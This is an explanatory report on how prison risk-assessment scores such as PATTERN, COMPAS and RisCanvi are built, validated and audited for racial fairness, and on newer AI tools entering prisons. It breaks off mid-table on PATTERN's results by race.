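# What decades of prison risk-assessment tools teach about deploying AI over incarcerated people

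## How prison risk scores work and where AI now enters prisons

A risk-assessment tool is a fixed scoring rule that turns facts about a person into an estimated chance that he or she will reoffend, break prison rules or miss a court date. Judges, parole boards and prison staff in the United States and many other countries consult these scores when deciding on bail, sentences, security levels and release. The method is actuarial, like life insurance pricing. The estimate is based on how often people with similar recorded traits reoffended in the past, not on an expert's impression of the individual.

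Illinois adopted the first risk-assessment tool for parole in 1933, and researchers have tested and criticised risk scores ever since. Prisons are now adopting a different kind of system, AI tools such as software that searches recorded phone calls and chatbots used in place of a caseworker. Hardly anyone has studied these tools in use, so the older scores are the main evidence on what happens when an institution applies automated judgements to the people it holds. How far that evidence applies to the newer systems depends partly on how the two kinds work.

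### Building a score

To build a tool, a developer takes people who left prison some years ago and checks their records over a fixed period, often three years, for a new arrest or a return to prison. Traits that are more common among those who reoffended than among those who did not earn points, and traits with a stronger link earn more. Most modern developers set the weights with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each trait adds to the odds while holding the others constant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the field in *Man and Machine* (2026) reports that the designers of the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, seem to have weighted its nine factors this way and then rounded the results to whole numbers so that staff could easily add them.

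The developer then chooses cut-off scores that divide the totals into categories labelled low, medium and high. A careful developer also tests the rule on a second set of releases not used to build it, because a rule nearly always fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data.

The traits are either static factors, which the person cannot change, such as age at first arrest, or dynamic factors, which can change during a sentence, such as recent misconduct or a completed programme. The table below scores an invented prisoner, a 24-year-old serving a sentence for burglary, on an invented list. A total of 7 or less is low, 8 to 14 is medium, and 15 or more is high.

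| Item | Kind | Points | At entry | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrest before age 18 | static | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Previous convictions (he has three) | static | 2 each, up to 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Violent current offence | static | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No school certificate | dynamic | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Untreated drug problem | dynamic | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Misconduct reports in the past year | dynamic | 2 each, up to 6 | 0 | 2 |
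| Completed programmes | dynamic | −1 each, down to −3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Total** | | | **19 (high)** | **11 (medium)** |

He has earned his certificate, finished drug treatment and three other programmes, and received one misconduct report. Together these move him from high to medium. Two more reports would put him back in high. But his static items add up to 12, so his total can never fall below 9, which is too high for the low category. How much of a real score is fixed in this way depends on how its developer weighted static and dynamic factors.

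### From Burgess's tables to PATTERN

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He picked 21 factors and counted how many were favourable for each man, giving every factor the same weight. In a table covering 1,000 of the men, 1.5% of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors had violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with four or fewer. Those two groups were small, but between them the violation rate rose fairly steadily as the number of favourable factors fell.

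Some of Burgess's factors now look odd, including race or nationality, "mental age" and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Almost all the factors dated from around the time of sentencing, and only one, the man's punishment record, concerned his conduct in prison. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, conclude that the score cannot reasonably count as a measure of reform. They read it as a ranking of men by a criminal tendency that its makers took as fixed, and connect it to the eugenic belief that an inborn inferior class commits most crime. They also say that this origin does not by itself condemn the tools in use today.

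Illinois remained the only state with such an instrument until the 1960s. California and the federal government followed in the 1970s, and 26 other states had joined them by 2004. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, traces how the model shifted over the century from Burgess's social types to scores that rely on criminal history. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* classes the tools of this period as a second generation, which replaced unaided professional judgement with numeric predictions from static factors.

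The Level of Service Inventory, revised in the 1990s, belongs to the next generation. It adds questions about present circumstances, such as work, companions and drug use, so that a caseworker can see what might lower the score. It is among the most widely used instruments in the world for sentencing and probation. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from Equivant, formerly Northpointe, which publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found that a weighted sum of a person's traits came close to its scores, so the tool most people have in mind when they talk about algorithms in criminal justice looks much like a points list. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one risk tool in actual use that relied on advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results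 of many decision trees.

US federal prisons use PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Justice Department's research arm developed it in 2019. The current version, 1.3, dates from May 2022. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, PATTERN has four static and eleven dynamic factors and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. It uses separate scales and cut-offs for men and women.

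*The First Step Act of 2018* (Department of Justice, 2020) contains the full points table for the previous version. On the scale for men's general reoffending, a prisoner aged 25 or under got 35 points for age, and one over 60 got none. Criminal history added between 0 and 40 points. Completing more than ten programmes took off 8 points, residential drug treatment 6, a school certificate 4 and prison work 2. Together these could remove at most 20 points, half the maximum for criminal history.

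In the department's worked examples, a 25-year-old man with a five-year sentence for drug trafficking enters with 57 points, which is high. If he completes everything open to him and keeps a clean record, he leaves with 21, which is low. Of the 36 points he loses, 14 come from growing older, which the department lists as a static item. If he refuses every programme and commits serious infractions, he leaves with 63. A 45-year-old first offender convicted of fraud enters with one point. If he behaves in much the same way and also declines treatment for a drug problem, he leaves with 36, which is medium.

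Staff no longer do this arithmetic by hand. They press a button and the software pulls the inputs from the prison database. The Federal Bureau of Prisons tells its staff in *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) that a person's level ordinarily changes because of age, completed programmes and incident reports. GAO found that only ten of the 48 programmes and one of the 73 other activities on the Bureau's approved list in August 2025 lower the score.

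PATTERN predicts whether a person will be arrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. About 45% of people who leave federal prison are arrested or returned in that time. The Department of Justice considered counting only convictions, but estimated that half of the reconviction data was missing. The score therefore partly predicts whom the police will arrest.

### What a PATTERN category decides

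Under the First Step Act, eligible prisoners earn time credits that can move them sooner to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk over consecutive assessments. Up to 365 days of credit can come off the sentence, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Federal Time Credit Application*. People with certain convictions, including many for violent and sexual offences, cannot earn credits.

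Risk level matters most when a prisoner wants to use the credits. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, prisoners qualify for early supervised release if they were rated minimum or low risk at their last reassessment, and for early transfer to a halfway house or home confinement if they were rated minimum or low at their last two. Someone rated medium or high needs the warden's approval, which requires a finding that the person would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower their risk through programmes, and is unlikely to reoffend. GAO points out that, in practice, a person can earn credits without attending a programme, because the Bureau awards credits for being in good standing. Completing the right programmes still helps, because it lowers the score that determines whether the person can use the credits.

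A small difference in points can therefore change a man's risk category. In the Justice Department's 2020 examples, a man with 30 points counts as low risk and a man with 32 as medium, and two minor infractions add two points.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026), counted 141,209 federal prisoners with a PATTERN score at the end of 2024. Of these, 55% were minimum or low risk, 19% medium and 26% high. More than 60,000 people were therefore at the medium or high levels, where a warden's approval is necessary, although some of them could not have earned credits anyway. The share at minimum or low risk was 83% among women, 53% among men and 93% among people aged 65 or over. PATTERN rated 59% of Black prisoners and 35% of white prisoners medium or high risk. Determining whether the tool makes more mistakes about one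 group than the other requires comparing scores with what people did after release, not just comparing the groups' ratings.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

Several measures of accuracy are in common use, and they can give quite different impressions of the same tool. Suppose a prison system scores 100 people, releases all of them and follows them for three years, with these invented results:

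| Category | Predicted risk | People | Reoffended | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Medium | 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| High | 67% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All | | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here 40%. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. This tool is well calibrated. It predicted that 20% of people in the low category would reoffend, and 8 of the 40 did. The predicted and actual rates also match in the other two rows.

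The other measures require a decision about who counts as flagged. Say that staff flag only the high category.

- The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, is 10 out of 60, or 17%.
- The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool missed, is 20 out of 40, or 50%.
- The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

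With the same tool and the same people, flagging the medium category too lowers the false negative rate to 20%, but it raises the false positive rate to 47% and lowers the positive predictive value to 53%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, because it weighs holding people back needlessly against failing to prevent offences.

AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended was scored above a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 40 people who reoffended and the 60 who did not make 2,400 possible pairs. In 1,384 pairs the person who reoffended is in the higher category, and in 672 the two share a category, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore (1,384 + 336) / 2,400, or about 0.72. For comparison, the Justice Department's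 2020 figures for PATTERN were 0.77 to 0.79. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If this tool had predicted a 95% risk for the high category, its AUC would still be 0.72, but the percentage would badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

When an outcome is rare, most of the people a tool flags can be false alarms. Suppose 10 people in 100 reoffend violently. A tool with the first pair of error rates above would flag 5 of those 10 and 15 of the other 90, so three out of four flagged people would be false alarms. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is even less helpful, because a rule that flags nobody is right more than 95% of the time if fewer than 5% of people reoffend.

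### Three uses of newer AI

Custody classification assigns a prisoner to a security level, which governs movement, supervision and access to programmes. Prisons have long done this with their own points lists, which staff fill in at set intervals. The newer proposal is to predict prisoners' behaviour continuously from current data. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan, which has four security levels for its general population, scheduled a pilot of such a system at selected men's prisons for 1 December 2026. People at the lower levels there have better access to vocational training and higher education, so a wrong prediction can keep a prisoner out of programmes that might have improved their next prediction.

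The second use is monitoring prisoners' calls and messages, which pass through equipment that private companies run. Staff have always had more recordings than they could listen to, so monitoring software transcribes the speech and picks out passages for them to check. Yael Eiger, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also taught in prisons, describes these communication services in UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026). One company, Securus, dominates the market, prisoners pay for each message, and some messages never arrive or are rejected without a reason. Prisoners have few other ways to reach their families.

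In counselling, the AI talks directly to the prisoner. At a trade show for prison and police officials, Eiger photographed AIDA, a booth where incarcerated people talk with an AI chatbot instead of a caseworker. Such a system raises the problem of dual loyalty, familiar to prison doctors, because it serves both the prisoner and the institution holding them. A points list doesn't raise this problem because prisoners don't confide in it.

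These systems differ most from the older tools in their inputs. The Public Safety Assessment uses 9 recorded items, PATTERN 15 and Burgess's tables 21, and few of the older instruments need more than several dozen. A clerk can check each item against a file, and a prisoner who knows the list can point out errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats simpler statistics on inputs like these. They expect the largest gains from audio, video and text. Call monitoring and chatbots process speech and text, while the new classification systems use data that change from day to day.

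Their review also separates the recorded facts that influence a judge from relevant signs that never reach the file, such as remorse, and from noise, such as a person's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. Software that analyses prisoners' speech takes in some of those unrecorded signs and some of the noise. It might find useful signs that no points list ever contained, or patterns in how people talk that have little to do with what they will do. Errors in transcribing accents or slang can also cause mistakes before the software predicts anything.

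## Follow-up studies of how well the scores predict reoffending

A follow-up study tests a risk score against what people later did. Researchers score a group of prisoners from their records, wait a fixed period after release, usually one to five years, and count how many were rearrested, reconvicted or returned to prison.

Many of these studies calculate scores retrospectively from old records. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, before any prison used the tool, known as PATTERN. Consultants calculated the scores each person would have received at their first and last assessments in prison, then checked for arrests and returns to federal custody. Among the men, 28.5% had been arrested or returned to federal custody within one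 year, 39.8% within two and 46.8% within three. Because the rate rises so much over time, raw reoffending rates from studies with different follow-up periods are not comparable.

### Pooled results for many tools

In 2012 Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, and three colleagues pooled 73 samples containing 24,827 people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the study's average AUCs as 0.66 for any offence, 0.72 for violent offences and 0.74 for sexual offences. Of the people rated moderate or high risk for any offence, 52% went on to offend, according to the National Elf Service's research summary, *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*. Fazel's team concluded that the tools were good at identifying low-risk people, but that the evidence did not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

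A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues covered six tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, used stricter criteria. They found 36 studies of 11 common tools, covering 597,665 people, but based their main result on the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no author who had helped build the tool. AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The revised Level of Service Inventory had the most evidence, with a pooled AUC of 0.64 from six studies. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use, had the highest pooled AUC, 0.73, but from only two studies, too few to show that one tool was better than another.

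Their restriction mattered because small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to give higher AUCs. For Static-99, which estimates the risk of sexual reoffending, the highest AUC came from a small study co-written by the tool's developers. Two of the 11 tools had been tested only by their developers, and another two had no qualifying study.

Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. One followed 17,455 men and found that the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. AUC does not measure this kind of error, and nobody had published a calibration check for most of these tools. Most of the studies did not report false positive and false negative rates either.

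Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias, although they note that their checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. A common fault, found in ten of the 16, was that researchers tracked reoffending in only one state or region. If a person moved away and police arrested him elsewhere, the researchers counted him as not having reoffended.

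### PATTERN's accuracy

PATTERN's developers had far more data than most, building and testing the tool on 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015, according to *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022). After reviewers found coding and scoring errors, the Justice Department rebuilt it as version 1.3. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for that version. The 2024 review, which GAO still listed as the latest in January 2026, gives AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 at the last assessment before release. These AUCs are at or above the top of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools.

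Sources disagree about whether that is good. The National Institute of Justice calls any AUC of 0.714 or more a strong prediction. Fazel and colleagues don't use such labels, because researchers set the thresholds inconsistently, but they describe a set of results with AUCs as high as 0.75 as poor to moderate.

Of the 35,136 men in the 2024 review, 16,436 were arrested or returned to custody within three years. PATTERN's general reoffending scale had rated 4,963 of them minimum or low risk. It had rated 5,393 of the other 18,700 men medium or high risk. The tool classified about 70% of the men correctly, compared with about 53% for a rule that predicted no one would reoffend. The reoffending rate was 9.6% for minimum-risk men, 31.4% for low, 58.9% for medium and 77.5% for high. However, the same score corresponds to different rearrest rates in different racial groups.

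The prediction is much weaker for rare outcomes. Only 285 of the 5,157 women had an arrest for violence. The scale for violent reoffending rated 389 women medium or high risk, including 69 of the 285, and missed the other 216.

Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) also found PATTERN highly predictive in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, which they present as its first external validation. Labrecque and Hester are the two consultants the Institute hired for its own reviews, so the published evidence on PATTERN comes largely from people who work with the department that runs it. That is a reason for some caution, given what Fazel and colleagues found about developers' own studies. However, the 2024 review prints full counts by race, sex and risk level, so anyone can recalculate its error rates.

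### Changes in the score during a sentence

Congress wanted a tool whose scores prisoners could lower. The 2024 review examined whether scores fell among the 34,093 people with at least two assessments. Between their first and last assessments, the average score for general reoffending fell by 7.5 points among men and 7.7 among women. About 30% of the men moved to a lower risk category, 67% stayed in the same one and 3% moved to a higher one.

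Ageing accounted for 32% of that fall on the men's general scale (2.4 of 7.5 points) and 17% on the women's. On the men's violence scale, where scores change less, it accounted for 47% of the change. The rest came from items such as courses and conduct.

Changes in a man's score during his sentence also help predict reoffending. Within three years, 35.5% of the men who had moved down a category had reoffended, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed in the same one and 64.8% of those who moved up. Because these groups had different starting scores, the consultants ran a regression that held the first score constant. Each point gained during the sentence raised the odds of reoffending by about 6%, and each point lost lowered them by a similar amount. If a man whose score never changes has a 50% chance of reoffending, a man who entered prison with the same score but dropped by the average 7.5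 points has a chance of about 39%. The men's three-year AUC was also higher at the last assessment (0.775) than at the first (0.739).

This is good evidence that reassessing people is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the programmes work, because prisoners choose whether to enrol and a man who finishes six courses may have already decided to stop offending. The regression also treats all points alike, so it doesn't show whether points lost by completing a course predict as large a drop in reoffending as points lost by getting older.

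These results are also hard to apply to prisoners today, because nobody released in 2018 or 2019 had a PATTERN score to lower. Since January 2020 the score has affected when people can leave, so a prisoner may now take a course mainly for the points. If many do, completing a course will become a weaker sign of change than it was in the older records. The Institute said that its next review would be the first to include people scored before their release. There is also a small difference in scoring, because the Bureau gives education credit to prisoners on the waiting list for a school certificate course and the researchers who built and tested the tool did not.

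### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009. It combines 43 items, 20 static and 23 dynamic, in a regression and sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Staff consult it when they advise on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data.

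Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. This was difficult because courts are slow, and a man may return to prison two years after his release for a crime he committed before his first sentence. Catalonia counts a person as a recidivist only if he commits a new crime within five years of release and goes to prison for it. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program, and researchers at the Catalan justice department corrected samples of its output until its labels matched theirs. The program reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015.

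The test used the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison within five years. RisCanvi's predictions were correct for 71.5% of them. But it flagged only about 90 of the roughly 550 people who returned, missing 84.3% of them. It also flagged about 70 of the roughly 1,330 who did not return, or 5.2%. Predicting that nobody would return would have been almost as accurate, at about 71%.

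An earlier group of releases shows even more clearly why accuracy alone is a weak measure. Among people released between 2010 and 2014, 44% returned to prison, and RisCanvi classified 60.8% of the group correctly. Its accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher for people released in 2019, but it missed about the same share of those who returned. Fewer people in the 2019 group reoffended, which raises the accuracy of a tool that rarely flags anyone.

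Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of returners the tool flagged and the share of non-returners it did not flag, so a rule that flags nobody gets 50%. RisCanvi got 55.3% on the 2019 releases.

Singh and Castillo then trained two replacements on the older releases. One was CatBoost, a machine-learning method that an outside audit had recommended to Catalonia in 2024. It builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other was a points list like those that clerks once added up by hand. A computer searched for the best non-negative whole-number weight for each of the 43 items. Ruling out negative weights meant that progress on an item could never raise a person's score, a safeguard RisCanvi lacks.

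The table applies the published error rates to the people released in 2019, with head counts rounded to the nearest ten. The text below explains the last row.

| Rule | Returned, flagged | Returned, missed | Stayed out, flagged | Stayed out, not flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No return" for everyone | 0 | 550 | 0 | 1,330 | 71% | 50% |
| RisCanvi | 90 | 460 | 70 | 1,260 | 71.5% | 55.3% |
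| CatBoost | 480 | 70 | 620 | 710 | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Points list | 460 | 90 | 570 | 760 | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| Lowest of 78 points lists | 380 | 170 | 370 | 960 | 71.2% | 70.6% |

The points list scored within a point of CatBoost on both measures. Both flagged most of the people who returned, but they also wrongly flagged about 600 people, compared with RisCanvi's 70. Their lower accuracy figures reflect these errors, which do serious harm if a flag means a longer wait for parole.

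Two features of the study exaggerate the contrast with RisCanvi. First, Singh and Castillo report errors at a single cut-off for each model and give no AUC. Some of RisCanvi's misses may come from a high cut-off rather than poor ranking, and a lower one would have missed fewer people. Second, for releases after 2014, the training data included only people who had already returned, because nobody could yet confirm who would stay out for five years. About 55% of the training cases were therefore returners, compared with 29% of the test cases. A model trained on such a mixture tends to predict too many returns, which helps explain the new models' false alarms.

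Singh and Castillo also compared error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On the 2019 releases, the largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups was 7.5 percentage points for RisCanvi, 11.4 for CatBoost and 2.5 for the points list. They take this as a reason to prefer the simple points list. On the training data, however, the points list had a larger gap than CatBoost, 30.1 points compared with 17.8. A small gap in one year's releases is weak evidence that the gap will be small in the next, especially when some groups are small. Women made up only 655 of the 17,542 releases.

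### Simple and complex models

CatBoost's tie with the points list fits the mixed record of machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. They suggest that complex models gain most when the data contain patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, such as an item that matters only in combination with another. A short list of facts about age, criminal record and work may contain few such patterns. CatBoost used the same 43 items as the points list, so the result doesn't show how well a model that reads case notes or interview transcripts would predict reoffending.

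A second experiment explains why more elaborate modelling may add so little. Many different points lists predict about equally well, and the data give no reason to choose one over another. If two lists disagree about a prisoner, his category depends on the developer's arbitrary choice between them. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points lists whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose gaps between groups were similarly small. They then measured how often two of these lists gave the same answer about the same person.

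In principle they could disagree a lot. Suppose there are K models, and r of them are wrong about a given person. Then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about him. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everybody, and from this Singh and Castillo derive a minimum for the average agreement:

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and δ is the fractional part of μ. With 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, μ is 27.3 and δ is 0.3, and the minimum comes to about 54%.

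The observed figure was 91%, far above the minimum, because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. All 78 lists gave the same answer for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, even though their weights differed a lot. If the recorded facts about someone are misleading, different weights rarely help. This suggests that the information limits accuracy more than the method does, at least for points lists. Earlier researchers found more disagreement among models trained on COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo think their own requirements on weights and group gaps may have made their models agree more.

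The 78 lists did not all agree about the other 30%, roughly 560 people, most of whom had scores near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo propose giving these prisoners the lowest score that any list produces, so that the rule flags a person only if every list does. They base this on the criminal-law principle that doubt should favour the accused, and describe it as an appeal that succeeds automatically. The rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than the single points list did, but missed about 80 more who returned. Its balanced accuracy was higher than averaging the lists or choosing one at random.

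Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the extra missed returns reduce public safety. Part of the gain comes from correcting for the lopsided training data. RisCanvi advises the staff who make the decisions, so a better score would help only if it changed what they decide.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

No follow-up study measures crime directly. PATTERN's reviewers count arrests, so they include people who are never convicted and miss offenders who are never caught. Singh and Castillo rejected arrest as a measure because courts examine the evidence before convicting, and because police arrest some groups at higher rates than others. A tool trained on arrests can therefore direct even more attention to groups that already receive extra attention.

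Using new arrests to measure reoffending can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose two men commit the same thefts, but police know one of them from an earlier conviction and go to his door first. He is more likely to be arrested again, and his record also raises his score. If he is arrested, his higher score is counted as a correct prediction, even though it partly predicted where police would look. How much this inflates AUCs is unknown, but the effect would be largest for tools that rely on criminal history.

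The stricter Catalan definition of reoffending excludes new crimes that end in a fine or a community sentence, and it takes five years to apply. In 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to count reconvictions for PATTERN. GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too soon to say whether researchers could collect and use the data.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

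A follow-up study can include only people who were free to reoffend. This limitation matters most for bail and parole, where an official chooses whom to release. Suppose a tool gives 100 arrested people a 50% risk each, and a judge detains 50 of them because of threats and other warning signs that the form doesn't record. Of the 50 she releases, 15 reoffend. Of the 50 she detains, 35 would have reoffended. The tool was right about the 100, but researchers see a rate of 30% and conclude that it overestimates risk. If the judge had instead relied on impressions unrelated to risk, the rate among those she released would have been about 50%, matching the tool's estimate. Researchers usually can't tell from the records whether a judge's decisions were related to risk.

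Most prisoners eventually leave, so studies of prison releases have less of this problem. But they describe the people who leave in a given year, not everyone inside. Many people enter and leave on short sentences, while a prisoner serving thirty years rarely appears in a release cohort, although staff score him regularly. The 2024 PATTERN review also left out people whom another authority was waiting to take into custody.

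Supervision after release can lower or raise the number of recorded failures. If an officer helps a high-risk man find work and he stays out of trouble, his score counts as a false positive, though he might have reoffended without that help. Close supervision can also produce failures, because the outcome PATTERN predicts includes any return to federal custody, and someone under frequent checks has more chances to break a condition of release.

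### Moving a tool to a new place or decade

Risk-assessment tools are often less accurate on populations other than the one they were developed on. OxRec, which estimates the risk of violent reoffending after prison, had an AUC of 0.76 in the 2016 study that introduced it. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested it on 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71, a modest drop that still left the tool useful for ranking people by risk.

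Calibration is more fragile, because it fails whenever the base rate changes, even if the tool was not imported from elsewhere. In Catalonia, a score that correctly predicted 44 returns per 100 people released between 2010 and 2014 would have predicted about one and a half times too many for the people released in 2019, even if it had ranked them just as well. Calibration can also fail for groups within a single population. Fazel and colleagues cite studies in which the Post Conviction Risk Assessment was poorly calibrated for women and for the youngest and oldest people on probation.

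Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but it needs recent data on reoffending, which accumulates slowly. Catalonia's justice department lacked the staff to regularly label outcomes for newly released people, so RisCanvi often ran on old data. In the United States, the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed how police made arrests, and the National Institute of Justice warned that this could affect its later reviews. A tool retrained on data from those years could learn patterns of policing that have already ended.

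## Statistical audits and the mathematics of fairness between groups

A tool that ranks people well overall can still make different mistakes about different groups. In 2016, journalists and their critics checked the same Florida records of COMPAS scores for such differences and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers trying to settle the dispute found a mathematical limit on what any risk score can achieve. That limit explains some, but not all, of PATTERN's results by race.

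### Two audits of COMPAS

Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They searched public records for new charges over the next two years. In *Machine Bias* (2016) they treated a score of 5 or more out of 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. Their published counts give these figures:

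| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended despite a low score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given white defendants low scores far more often than Black defendants.

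Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a judge cannot know who will reoffend and needs to know what a score means. By that standard the tool looked fair, because 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, the Black figure should have been lower than the white one. Three criminologists, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, checked calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) and found that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest in both groups, with an AUC of about 0.7 for each.

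In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein reported an error in the records. The journalists had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. This makes the base rates and positive predictive values in the table too high, but it does not affect the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within a single outcome group.

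### Why both audits could be right

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sets of findings follow from each other. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Np of them reoffend, and the tool flags all but the share it misses, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

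FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same PPV and FNR for both must have different false positive rates. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 975 | 780 |
| Wrong flags | 650 | 520 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
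| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29%, but only by changing the share of reoffenders the tool misses or the risk among the people it flags. If flagged people in that group still have a 60% risk of reoffending, the tool must miss 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still misses 35%, flagged people will have a 69% risk in the first group and a 60% risk in the second, so the tool will flag the second group on weaker evidence.

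Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version for scores without a cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend (y), and equal average scores across groups for people who do not (x). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0. All three requirements can therefore be met in exactly two cases, when the base rates are equal or when the tool predicts perfectly. They also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only when it is close to one of those cases.

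The formula also shows how much of a gap comes from base rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38%. The difference in base rates alone accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap between the groups.

More complex methods have the same limit. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on National Institute of Justice records. All four wrongly flagged Black people as likely to reoffend at rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for white people.

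### PATTERN's results by race and ethnicity

Congress required the Justice Department to check PATTERN for racial and ethnic neutrality, and the National Institute of Justice did so for people released in 2018–19. The table covers the men's general scale over three years of follow-up and counts a medium or high rating as a flag. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between each group's chance of reoffending and that of white men with the same score.

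| Group | Men | Reoffended | Flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV | Difference at same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,869 | 43% | 38% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
| Black | 14,750 | 50% | 59% | 41% | 23% | 66% | −6.6 |
| Hispanic | 7,514 | 42% | 39% | 23% | 39% | 66% | −4.3 |
| Native American | 1,421 | 72% | 65% | 41% | 25% | 83% | +12.5 |
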